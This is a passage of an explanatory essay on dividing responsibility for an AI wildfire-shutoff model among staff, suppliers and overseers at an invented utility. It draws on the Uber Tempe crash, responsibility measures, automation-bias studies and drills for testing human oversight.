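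The diagrams also contain resources, such as a dataset or a warning, which one actor produces and others use. Besides the responsibility links, arrows can show that an actor uses a resource, is subordinate to another actor, or acts in place of one, and a looser "association" covers any other relationship. For the utility, the "uses" arrow is the most valuable. The mapping team produces the map, the model uses the map to produce a score, and the duty manager uses the score, so the arrows show how an old map can affect the score she uses.

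Specialists from the relevant fields build the diagram together. They list the people and systems involved in daily operation, add what those people use, and work back to whoever developed or supplied it. Then they check each occurrence against seven guidewords, a technique that Ryan and colleagues adapted from HAZOP and earlier studies of responsibility. They ask whether it could be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated or in conflict with another, missing, early or late, or incorrect.

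### The collision in Tempe

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the 2018 Uber collision that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. As she pushed a bicycle across the road, the car's software kept reclassifying her and discarded the record of her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going or give a warning in time. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted. The table summarizes their analysis of the accident investigators' findings.

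| Finding | Actor | Causal contribution | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention at the wheel | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis of an experimental system | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Automatic braking switched off | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Weak safety culture | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
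| Little state or federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |
| Crossing the road illegally | Pedestrian | Yes | None |
| Emergency response | Emergency services | No | None |

Seven of the eight findings were causal contributions, and four of those were Uber's. No court ruled on any of the four. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and Uber settled the family's civil claim without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test civil liability for accidents involving AI. A court might still have cleared Uber, because Ryan and colleagues found no specific legal duty behind its four failings. For three of them, they found only a departure from good engineering practice.

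Their most debatable judgement is to hold Uber morally responsible for its weak safety culture but treat the poor risk analysis as only a causal contribution, because staff worked under heavy pressure to deliver and the choice may not have been voluntary. That could excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a much weaker excuse for the company, which passed the pressure on to its staff. Public documents name no individual engineers, so the diagram shows Uber as a single actor and cannot separate the engineers' responsibility from the company's.

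Ryan and colleagues' other example is a tool they are developing to predict whether a diabetic patient will soon have a complication such as a heart attack. Using the guidewords, they found many possible problems, including gaps in the training data and misleading explanations. But most of the remedies for bad predictions gave the doctor more to do, such as checking the explanation, discussing it with the patient and following up. They realised that this could lengthen consultations and make the doctor a liability sink. A utility should therefore also count how many of its own remedies add work for the duty manager.

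Ryan and colleagues say they still need to show that the method has uncovered and eased real problems. Their evidence so far is two examples of their own and the opinions of expert reviewers. Even so, the method is a low-effort way to question an allocation before anyone relies on it.

### Running the guidewords over the shutoff

Suppose the utility has made the three repairs above and given each remaining duty to whoever seemed the natural choice. Applying the guidewords then reveals these illustrative defects.

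| Guideword | Defect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Standby crews wait only beside circuits scoring just below the threshold of 0.2 percent | Place some crews beside circuits with old or disputed data, whatever their score |
| Misassigned | The executive reviews her own threshold | A safety director who reports to the board reviews it |
| Overloaded | The duty manager handles standby and restoration on the evening she makes the shutoff decision | A field supervisor runs the standby crews and patrols, and she gives only the orders to cut and restore power |
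| Duplicated or conflicting | Developers raise the forecast wind in a canyon, and the meteorologist, unaware of this, adds his own allowance | Only the developers change the number, and he records any disagreement beside it |
| Missing | When an old map makes a score unavailable, nobody has the job of sending a crew to look at the trees | The supervisor of the tree-cutting crews sends one, and if it cannot report by the deadline the procedure assumes that the trees have grown |
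| Early or late | Developers check the model after the fire season but install new versions before it | They test each new version on past seasons before installing it |
| Incorrect | Control-room staff check a switching order against the same grid map that produced it | They check it against current readings or with a crew at the switch |

The standby defect would have mattered on the evening of the fire, because the circuit scored 0.09 percent, so far below the threshold that no crew would have been near it. The duty had a competent holder, but the utility had defined it using the same incorrect score.

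The misassigned review shows that the four conditions are not enough, since the executive meets all of them but has a reason to find that her threshold was right. Banks often deal with this by dividing control into three lines. The people who run a system are responsible for its results, a separate group sets risk policy and challenges them, and auditors check both. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) applies that division to financial firms that use many AI agents, which can each follow their rules but together discriminate against customers. It treats proving that such a system has no responsibility gaps as intractable, and instead names a human role to answer for each capability. A small utility may not have staff for three lines, but it could hire an outside auditor.

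Changes made to fix gaps or overlaps need the same review as the original assignment of duties. The safety director, for example, can't do much without access to the model's past scores, and the tree-cutting supervisor may be overloaded if ten maps expire in the same week.

### What a responsibility chart hides

Many organisations would record the result in a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and people across the top. A letter in each cell shows whether that person is responsible for doing the work, accountable for it, consulted beforehand or informed. The template in UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* allows only one A in each row. The Project Management Institute (2026) calls one accountable owner per outcome the central rule, and now recommends it for teams that include AI agents. In *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), the accountable party is the one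 person with yes-or-no authority over the activity. "Responsible" in these charts means only role responsibility for doing a task, not blame.

A chart for the duty on map age might give the analyst an R, the head of mapping an A, the developers a C and the duty manager an I. The row would look the same if the head of mapping had no budget, if the software could not display survey dates, or if the review came a month too late. It also has no link to the row for the risk score, although the score depends on the map.

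A responsibility chart can also leave a gap when data goes out of date. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026), which covers a similar kind of system, divides responsibility for AI groundwater models among data providers, developers, model users and the public. It makes the providers both responsible and accountable for data quality, while developers and users are consulted and the public is informed. If the utility's map supplier had the same role, it could fulfil it by delivering a map that was correct on the survey date, even if the map was too old to use two years later. Whether the map is too old depends on how fast the eucalyptus grows and how close it is to the line, which the utility knows better than the supplier.

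The chart also leaves out the people entitled to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that its own chart does not list outside bodies as accountable or consulted for anything, although every record is ultimately meant for them. At the invented utility, those outsiders would include the regulator and the 40 households.

McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* argues that these charts often leave it unclear who decides, because too many people end up with a vote or a veto. McKinsey has an interest in the criticism because it offers a different method, but the ambiguity is real. A C beside the meteorologist's name does not show whether his objection stops the duty manager or she only has to hear it. The chart is still a useful one-page index, and the utility could add columns for what each holder needs and who can stop the action.

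### When the model leaves its domain

A utility can reassign duties within its own organization, but it cannot simply move a duty to a supplier, which may contest the change. *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems* (Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes a division of duties between companies for AI systems that steer oil, gas and geothermal drills. It uses "operator" for the company running the rig, not for a person on shift.

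- The operator sets physical limits that the AI may not exceed, keeps an emergency stop that overrides it, and prepares a fallback plan.
- The vendor answers for whether the training data represent real conditions, for testing across the whole operational design domain, and for the system's stability when sensor readings change slightly.
- The integrator, which connects the AI to the rig, answers for clear handovers between human and machine and for detecting faulty or falsified sensor readings.

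They add a presumption about liability that either side can overturn with evidence. If the AI causes harm while working inside its documented domain, the law would presume the vendor or integrator liable. If it was outside the domain, the law would presume the operator liable, because the operator should have intervened or left the autonomous mode off. A mandatory log of the AI's decisions would supply the evidence.

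The rule makes vendors answer for the conditions they claim to have tested and discourages companies from using a system outside them. It is only a proposal, though, and Hnatushenko and colleagues have not tested it on real accidents. They also name inaccurate data as a possible cause of a blowout, but give the data provider no share of the responsibility.

The rule is harder to apply to the shutoff model because who starts out liable depends on how its domain is worded. In this table, the fire with the two-year-old map stays the same and only the domain document changes. The wind and humidity are within the tested range in every version.

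| What else the domain document requires | Evening of the fire | Presumed liable | Could the utility have checked beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Inside | Developer or integrator | Yes, from weather stations |
| Tree data under a year old | Outside | Utility | Yes, from the survey date in the file |
| Vegetation similar to the training area | Disputed | Depends on the meaning of "similar" | Only with the developer's help |
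| Input data that match conditions on the ground | Outside | Utility | Only by inspecting the trees |

Requiring recent tree data gives a fair result, because the utility could read the date and had the power to withhold the score. If the document requires only the right weather, the developer starts out liable for a map it did not supply, though it could try to show that the utility had chosen to keep using the map. Requiring data that match conditions on the ground would unfairly favor the developer. The model would count as outside its domain whenever an input was wrong, so the utility would start out liable for every data error, including those nobody could have noticed from an office.

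Drilling has the same difficulty. Hnatushenko and colleagues would define the AI's domain partly by rock type and underground fluid pressure, but they stress that the AI cannot directly "see" the rock. If the AI misjudges the pressure, the rig's crew may believe that it is still inside its domain when it has already left.

An automatic check that compares each evening's inputs with the training data might well flag a pine forest if the developer had trained the model on dry grass. But it would probably have missed the old map, because the training data included thousands of short trees. The utility therefore needs one check for unfamiliar conditions and another for the age of the data.

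The presumption would be fairer with three changes. Only conditions that the utility can check before relying on a score should count against the utility. If the developer's automatic check raises no warning, the law should treat the model as inside its domain. The map supplier should have its own duty to attach a machine-readable survey date and to tell customers when a map is due for replacement. A utility could write these changes into its contracts even if no law adopted the presumption.

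### Three silent reviewers

Someone also has to approve the model's use on each circuit. Suppose three reviewers received the proposal for the invented circuit before the season, none of them objected, and the model went into use with the old map. Each reviewer's responsibility depends partly on the sign-off rule.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, measures an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome. An actor scores 0 if it did not cause the outcome and 1/(*k* + 1) if it did, where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before this actor alone could have changed the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, each supporter scores 1/6, because five others would have had to switch before one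 vote could change the result.

If one objection would have stopped the proposal, *k* is 0 and each silent reviewer scores 1. If two were required, one other reviewer would have had to object before anyone's silence mattered, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. The size of the panel affects the score only if it changes the number of objections required.

The sign-off rule also affects how many mistakes get through. The last two columns below assume, for illustration, that each reviewer independently misses a bad proposal 30 percent of the time and objects to a good one 5 percent of the time.

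| Objections needed to stop | *k* | Score of each silent reviewer | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 65.7% | 0.01% |

When the model is used on a dangerous circuit, the one-objection rule is probably worth its false alarms, since approving a bad proposal could destroy a town, while stopping a good one causes some delay. However, the figures overstate how well every rule works, because reviewers can make the same mistake. If three reviewers read the same summary and it omits the survey date, all three would miss that the map is old.

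If it takes two objections to stop a proposal and only the mapping reviewer objects, she scores 0 and her two colleagues each score 1, because either could have stopped it by joining her. This is a good reason to circulate objections before the others decide. The scores can add up to more than 1, so a court could not use them to divide compensation.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, however, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

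Suppose a reviewer thought there was a 10 percent chance that the proposal hid a dangerous circuit, and expected her colleagues to stay silent. Under the one-objection rule, her degree of blame for the approval is 0.1. If she had opened the file and seen the survey date, she might have been nearly certain of the danger, and her degree of blame would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to judge people by what they knew or by what they should have known. The utility can make this question easier to settle by giving her the duty to read the date.

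By design, the measure leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so it cannot replace moral judgement. It does seem to match how people judge one another in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a team playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgements better than a test of whether each member alone had changed the result. People may well judge more harshly after a fatal fire than they did in the game.

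### One person who can decide either way

Several researchers have recently used a stricter, all-or-nothing test, in which a person is responsible for an outcome only if at some point she could have prevented it no matter what everyone else did. If nobody passes the test, there is a gap. If more than one person passes, there is what the researchers call diffusion of responsibility, which can lead people to blame each other afterwards, or to do nothing because they expect someone else to act.

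By this test, the three silent reviewers are all responsible if one objection would have been enough to stop the proposal. If two were needed, none of them is responsible, because none could have stopped it alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them 1/2 in that case, which seems closer to the truth. The strict test is still useful because it identifies decisions that everyone involved can deny responsibility for.

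Jiang and Naumov discuss clemency for prisoners facing execution in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025). In many American states, clemency requires the support of both a board and the governor. The board cannot guarantee it because the governor may refuse, and the governor cannot grant it if the board refuses first. An innocent prisoner may then be executed without either being responsible in the strict sense. The utility would create the same gap if it cut power only when the meteorologist recommended it and the duty manager agreed. If the meteorologist made no recommendation and a fire started, neither of them alone could have ensured a shutoff.

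Changing the order of decisions sometimes closes a gap. In another of their examples, a woman and two men must send a mixed pair of dancers in matching colours to a competition, and they choose their costumes without consulting each other. If no pair matches, none of them could have prevented it alone, so there is a gap. If the woman chooses first, each man could have matched her, so the gap closes but responsibility is diffused between the two men. If the men choose first, only the woman is responsible. No order closes the gap in the clemency case or removes diffusion that already exists when people decide simultaneously.

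Naumov and Tao proved that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has already happened, there is no responsibility gap if and only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one person can settle the outcome either way. They call this an elected dictatorship, because earlier choices may determine who that person is. Their example is a dean who passes an unpopular decision to a committee that votes in secret. No committee member could have fixed the result alone, but the dean could have decided the matter either way, so the dean remains responsible. An executive who asks a committee to set the shutoff threshold remains responsible for the same reason.

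In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) studied decisions that people make in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. They proved that avoiding diffusion of responsibility requires an elected dictatorship, in which the group chooses one person to decide alone. They also proved that with only two people, one of them must have complete control from the start. Such control doesn't always prevent diffusion. The US Congress, for example, can pass a law over the president's veto, but if the president vetoes a bill and Congress then lets it die, both are responsible because both could have saved it.

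Checking for these faults gets difficult as decisions become more complex. Jiang and Naumov proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient general procedure can find gaps or diffusion, even when each person acts only once and in a fixed order. A utility can draw the few choices in a shutoff as a tree and check every branch by hand. It could not do this for all its suppliers, so it would have to rely on guidewords and named roles for them.

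The simplest way to close the gap in the shutoff decision is to let the duty manager cut the power or leave it on regardless of the meteorologist's advice. She is then the only person responsible in the strict sense, and without the right information she would also be a liability sink. Naumov and Tao accept that when people have incomplete information, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she also knew how to prevent it. If the score on her screen were misleading, the duty manager would have the power to prevent the fire but would not know how.

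The head of mapping would have that knowledge, but she also fails the strict test. She could not have guaranteed a shutoff, because the duty manager might have left the power on even if she had withheld the score. The test would therefore clear her of any responsibility for letting the utility use an old map, which is absurd. It counts only control and ignores influence. It also builds on the contested principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969 to argue against it.

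The utility can avoid much of this by treating the use of the score and the state of the line as two outcomes, each with its own decider. The head of mapping alone decides whether the score for a circuit is fit to use, and the duty manager alone decides whether the line stays live. If the score rests on an old map, the head of mapping is responsible for that, even if no fire starts. The duty manager is responsible for how she used the information she had, provided she could understand it and act on it before the wind rose.

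## Testing whether human overseers can exercise their responsibility

The utility should test before the fire season whether the duty manager could, in practice, overrule the model when it is wrong. After a fire, nearly everyone else in the decision chain has a reason to insist that she could have. Her ability to overrule it depends heavily on how the utility has divided the work between her and the software.

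### Who acts, and what that demands

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements: the software can advise while a person acts, both can decide and act, or the software can run whole functions while a person steps in when something fails. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses terms common in policy debates: human in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop or in command. This table combines the two schemes and applies them to the shutoff.

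| Arrangement | In the shutoff decision | What it demands of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or approval (in the loop) | The software recommends, and nothing happens until the duty manager gives the order | Judge each recommendation in time, using something besides the recommendation |
| Joint decision | She and the software can each open the breaker | Know what the software is doing, and settle conflicts quickly |
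| Automatic action under supervision (on the loop) | The software cuts the power unless she stops it | Stay alert through long periods when nothing needs stopping, then act before the breaker opens |
| Full automation (out of the loop) | The software cuts the power and nobody on shift watches | Nothing that evening, but the designers must have chosen safe limits and a fallback beforehand |
| Human in command | The executive sets the threshold and the limits on what the software may do | Foresee, months ahead, the situations those limits must cover |

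The last row can apply alongside any other row. The fictional utility has an executive in command and a duty manager who takes advice.

Sharma and Pursiainen also propose which modes suit which sectors:

| Sector | Routine work | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | On or in the loop | In command, for large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command |
| Water, wastewater and digital networks | On the loop, for inspections | In the loop, where an intervention affects safety or continuity of service |
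| Hospitals | In the loop | In command, for strategic or ethically sensitive decisions |
| Farming and food | On the loop | In the loop, where a failure could affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh environments | Out of or on the loop | In command, for the choice of mission |

These entries cover robots, drones and vehicles, not models that advise a control room. Their general scheme is more relevant to the shutoff decision. It reserves full automation for tasks no person could do, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, and requires human approval for decisions whose errors could cause major harm. By that rule, every shutoff should require the duty manager's approval.

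The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it in a control room. Its main weakness is that it chooses the mode largely by how serious an error would be, even though human approval improves safety only if the person catches errors. Sharma and Pursiainen call for drills and simulation-based training, and they warn that stress and a stream of alerts can degrade human judgement. But two utilities could fall in the same row of the table even if one gatekeeper has two hours and a field crew to check a decision and the other has five minutes and a score.

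Control rooms still use AI mostly for advice. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision tools in a grid control room, gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, so operators compare plans instead of accepting or rejecting one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that the tool still needs a way to show how uncertain its results are.

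Germany's rail network operator plans a display on which two people review each recommendation from its automated dispatching assistant. According to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025), the train dispatcher would accept or reject the recommendation, and the signal setter would then do the same. They would need to talk only if they disagreed. That saves time, but a signal setter who sees only that a colleague has accepted the recommendation may add little as a second check.

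*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that no system yet automates air traffic controllers' decisions, despite more than five decades of research. Rail companies, however, are exploring software that detects a disruption, reschedules the trains and carries out the change while supervisors adjust its settings, according to Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of grid, rail and air traffic operators, consider it an open question how far people can really oversee such systems.

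### How well people catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits described it in the 1990s. Early work on aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlook problems the automation fails to flag and act on incorrect advice. The invented fire would be a case of overlooking a problem, since a low score gave the duty manager no reason to look at the trees.

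The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds the same bias with newer AI tools, though its size varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A utility introduces the same extra effort if its duty manager can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it.

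It is much less clear that trained operators behave like these participants. Of the 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used lay people or crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had reason to finish quickly. Of the seven studies that gave experts tasks like their own work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

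*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It finds that people from the US Military Academy at West Point are better calibrated in their views of AI and less prone to automation bias than the general public. Training may explain the difference, but so may the kind of person who goes to West Point.

There seems to be no published trial that puts wrong AI advice in front of working grid, rail or air traffic operators and reports how much of it they catch. A utility therefore can't take an error rate from the literature. It would be equally rash to assume that its own experts are immune, because several conditions of the work could make them worse over time:

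- **Repetition.** Over-reliance grew with repeated use in an experiment that *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes, even when people used the AI only in short sessions spread over a longer period.
- **Trust.** In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who trusted the AI more followed more of its bad advice (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78), and users who trusted it less rejected more of its good advice (−0.74 to −0.90).
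- **Time pressure.** Earlier studies disagree about its effect, which may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists.

A duty manager who has seen 200 sound scores in a row may therefore be at her least careful when the map goes out of date. Telling her to check everything is unrealistic, because a tool saves no time if every output needs a full check. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* discusses a study in which pilots said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but also rejected reviewing every recommendation.

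Better displays help with some errors. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, while written explanations barely changed their reliance. A confidence display would not help with the old map, though, because the model would show high confidence in a wrong answer.

Oversight can also fail when nobody is biased. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which applies an oversight framework to air traffic control, identifies two risks for the controller's task. The controller and the supervisor may not know which of them is responsible, or the controller may have too much work.

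### How much of the action is hers

A duty manager could be alert and still make almost no difference to what happens. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They define a person's share of causal responsibility as the part of the action that the automation's information leaves undetermined. If an outsider who saw only the software's output could always predict whether the power would go off, the duty manager's share would be zero.

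The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has none. For a choice between two actions, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For software that only makes a recommendation, the human share is

share = *H*(*Z*|*R*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action and *R* the recommendation. *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the action for someone who doesn't know the recommendation, and *H*(*Z*|*R*) is the average entropy that remains for someone who does.

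Suppose the software recommends a shutoff on 10 percent of circuit-days (a circuit-day is one circuit on one day), and the duty manager cuts the power on 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. She then cuts it on 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.3 percent of all circuit-days.

- *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of an 11.3 percent choice, which is 0.509 bits.
- *H*(*Z*|*R*) is 0.1 × 0.286 + 0.9 × 0.141 = 0.156 bits.
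- Her share is 0.156 / 0.509, or about 31 percent.

About four-fifths of that share comes from days when she cuts the power without a recommendation. She rarely does this, but days without a recommendation are nine times as common as days with one. A utility that logged only her refusals to cut would miss most of what she contributes.

The next table gives the share for other ways of behaving, with the software still recommending a shutoff on 10 percent of circuit-days.

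| Behaviour | Cuts when the software recommends it | Cuts when it does not | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Usually follows | 95% | 2% | 31% |
| Often departs | 80% | 5% | 61% |
| Ignores the software | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 61 percent share may reflect stronger oversight than the 31 percent if the manager has information that the software lacks, but it may also mean that her decisions are erratic. A manager who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 100 percent, because the formula doesn't account for whether the action was right.

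The measure has other limits that matter for a utility. It averages over many days, so unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, which scores a single past event, it does not give her share for the evening of the fire. It credits her with everything the software does not explain, including the meteorologist's influence on her. The general formula also accounts for any other information the software supplies, such as the size of the score. If she tends to refuse shutoffs when the score is just above the threshold, the score explains part of her behaviour and her true share is below 31 percent. The model also assumes that behaviour is stable and ignores how long a decision takes.

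The model ignores time, so it gives the same share of responsibility to a manager who must approve a shutoff and one who must veto it, provided they make the same choices. But when a manager runs out of time on a busy evening, the power stays on if the shutoff requires her approval and goes off if it proceeds unless she vetoes it. The utility has to decide which outcome it prefers, and it may choose differently for a circuit in dry forest than for one that supplies a hospital.

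### When the software is better than the person

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share of responsibility for an ideal operator, who knows how good the software is and combines its output with her own observations. Their example was a weapon system that classifies targets, but the reasoning applies to any alert. Her share falls as the software gets better at telling real targets from false ones, and rises as she gets better at it. When the software does this more than twice as well as she does, her share drops below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If they are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor.

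The operator's share of responsibility also depends on whether she and the software weigh the possible errors alike. With software three times as good as the operator, her share was below 10 percent when they did. It rose to 40 or 50 percent when her cut-off for acting differed from the software's by more than a factor of ten. A duty manager who cares much more about the medical customers than the executive did would depart from the recommendations more often, and so have a larger share, without being any better at judging fire risk. The utility might or might not want this, and the executive should settle the question openly when she approves the threshold.

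Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. People have a significant share of the responsibility only when they contribute something of their own, such as independent information or better judgement about which action to choose.

Douer and Meyer then tested the ResQu measure in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Participants sorted items into two classes with the help of automated aids of varying quality. The measure's predictions correlated strongly with the share of responsibility participants took and with the share they felt they had. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on the aid too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal, roughly the reverse of automation bias. The experiments support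 ResQu as a description of how people use simple aids, but they don't show that a person with a small share deserves little blame, because someone can be at fault for failing to contribute.

### How observers hand out blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish earlier called the idea behind the liability sink the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

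*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) compares blame with the ResQu share in a cheese factory in Israel. An operator there watches 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, he presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor signals that a full tank is empty, and flushing it ruins the milk.

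About one alert in 4,000 is false. A wrong flush costs 5,040 shekels on average, while climbing up to inspect a tank that turns out to be empty delays production and costs 750. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty 99.8 percent of the time. Obeying the alert then costs about 11 shekels on average, compared with about 748 for inspecting the tank. An operator who minimises costs therefore always obeys, so his calculated share of responsibility is zero.

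The researchers asked five employees to judge an operator in three incidents. In one, he obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank. The control-room operator among the five thought him barely responsible, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave him all or most of the responsibility. In another, he left the room to inspect a tank and found that the alert was right. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the 15-minute delay, so they faulted him both for trusting an alert and for questioning one.

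Five people in one factory are too few for a general conclusion, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The critics also had a point about the ruined tank. The shift supervisor had filled it half an hour earlier, and a tank usually lasts four hours, so a phone call to him would probably have exposed the false alert. The calculation compared only obeying the alert with inspecting, and adding an easier option such as this call would change the best strategy. An operator's share of responsibility can be zero because nobody has thought to give them a useful way to check.

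Douer and Meyer similarly found in the laboratory that people attributed more responsibility to someone else than to themselves in the same situation. A related habit is the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain what others do by their character and overlook the circumstances.

Devitt (2022), writing about military targeting, would not blame an operator who had wrong information, unless the operator had kept herself from getting better information. But Devitt expects society to punish operators after an incident, while the people who built and deployed the system largely escape punishment. If Devitt is right, a utility can't rely on a fair inquiry to protect the duty manager. It needs evidence from before the fire of what someone in the duty manager's position could have done.

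### Five tests for an oversight post

These tests show whether the person on shift has the authority, information, time and competence that the duty requires. They apply to the job, meaning the screen, schedule, colleagues and authority that come with it. If every duty manager fails in the same way, better recruits won't help. All the numbers are illustrative.

Mussi and colleagues describe a concept from grid operation called the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Suppose dangerous wind will arrive at 21:00, battery deliveries take three hours and switching takes another half hour. The duty manager must then decide by 17:30. The software's scores arrive at 16:00, and the meteorologist takes an hour to check the four circuits it has flagged, which leaves the duty manager 30 minutes. If she needs ten minutes per circuit, she is ten minutes short. The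 utility can easily fix this by having the meteorologist pass her each circuit as he finishes it, so that she completes the last one at 17:10. Without that change, she would probably accept at least one recommendation without reading it.

For each kind of error in the hazard analysis, the utility lists the independent information the duty manager could see, meaning information that did not come from the model or its inputs. Live wind readings let her question the forecast. If the tree map is outdated, she has no independent information unless an inspector's note or a photograph reaches her screen, and a second opinion based on the same map would not count.

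A drill with planted errors lets the utility check whether the manager was right to refuse, which it usually can't tell on a real evening. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) offers one pattern for planting the errors. Its simulated AI suggested the best target in five of eight trials, a mediocre one in two and the worst in one, in varying order, and participants did not learn after each trial whether the suggestion had been good. A utility could replay past evenings with one altered input, such as an old map, a model from another region or a wrong switch, and give the manager the usual deadline. It should discuss the results with her afterwards.

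Errors are much more common in drills than in real life, so people look harder for them. Spacing planted errors among many ordinary replays makes a drill more realistic but gives the utility fewer results per hour. A short run of successes is also weak evidence that a manager is reliable. A manager who misses half of all errors has only a 3 percent chance of catching five in a row, but one who misses a fifth has a 33 percent chance, and it takes a run of 14 to bring that chance below 5 percent. A small utility would have to combine results from several managers and seasons to get enough data.

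**Override rates.** Many organisations count how often staff reject a recommendation and treat a rate near zero as a warning. It may be one, but very different managers can have the same rate. Suppose two managers each complete 40 drills, ten of them with bad recommendations. The software recommends cutting the power in half of the drills, and each manager rejects as many recommendations to cut it as to leave it on.

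| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations refused | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Good recommendations refused | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Override rate | 25% | 25% |
| ResQu share | 81% | 81% |

Manager A protects the town, while Manager B would do less damage by always agreeing with the software. Neither the override rate nor the ResQu share distinguishes them, so the utility needs the first two rows. *Engaging with AI* also uses these measures, recording separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. The ResQu share is more useful when it is very low. A share near zero over a whole season shows that the person is passing on the software's decisions, whether or not those decisions are good.

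To test whether managers are free to refuse a recommendation, the utility can look up what happened to those who refused one and turned out to be wrong, and compare them with those who accepted a wrong one. It can also compare the effort each choice takes, such as the number of clicks, forms and phone calls. If refusals lead to a call from the executive and acceptances never do, managers will learn from that regardless of the written policy. It would also help to ask managers anonymously whether they have ever accepted a score they doubted, since drills can't easily reproduce the fear of an angry boss.

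### When to move the duty

Some failures are easy to fix, for example by passing the circuits on one at a time. When the fix doesn't work, the utility should move the duty to someone who can carry it out. If the duty stays with a person who has failed these tests, she becomes a liability sink, someone who takes the blame for failures she couldn't prevent, and the test results would prove that the utility knew she couldn't carry out the duty.

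| Finding | Where the duty should go |
|---|---|
| The manager still has too little time after changes to the schedule | The executive, who decides before the season what happens to that circuit if nobody has time to review it |
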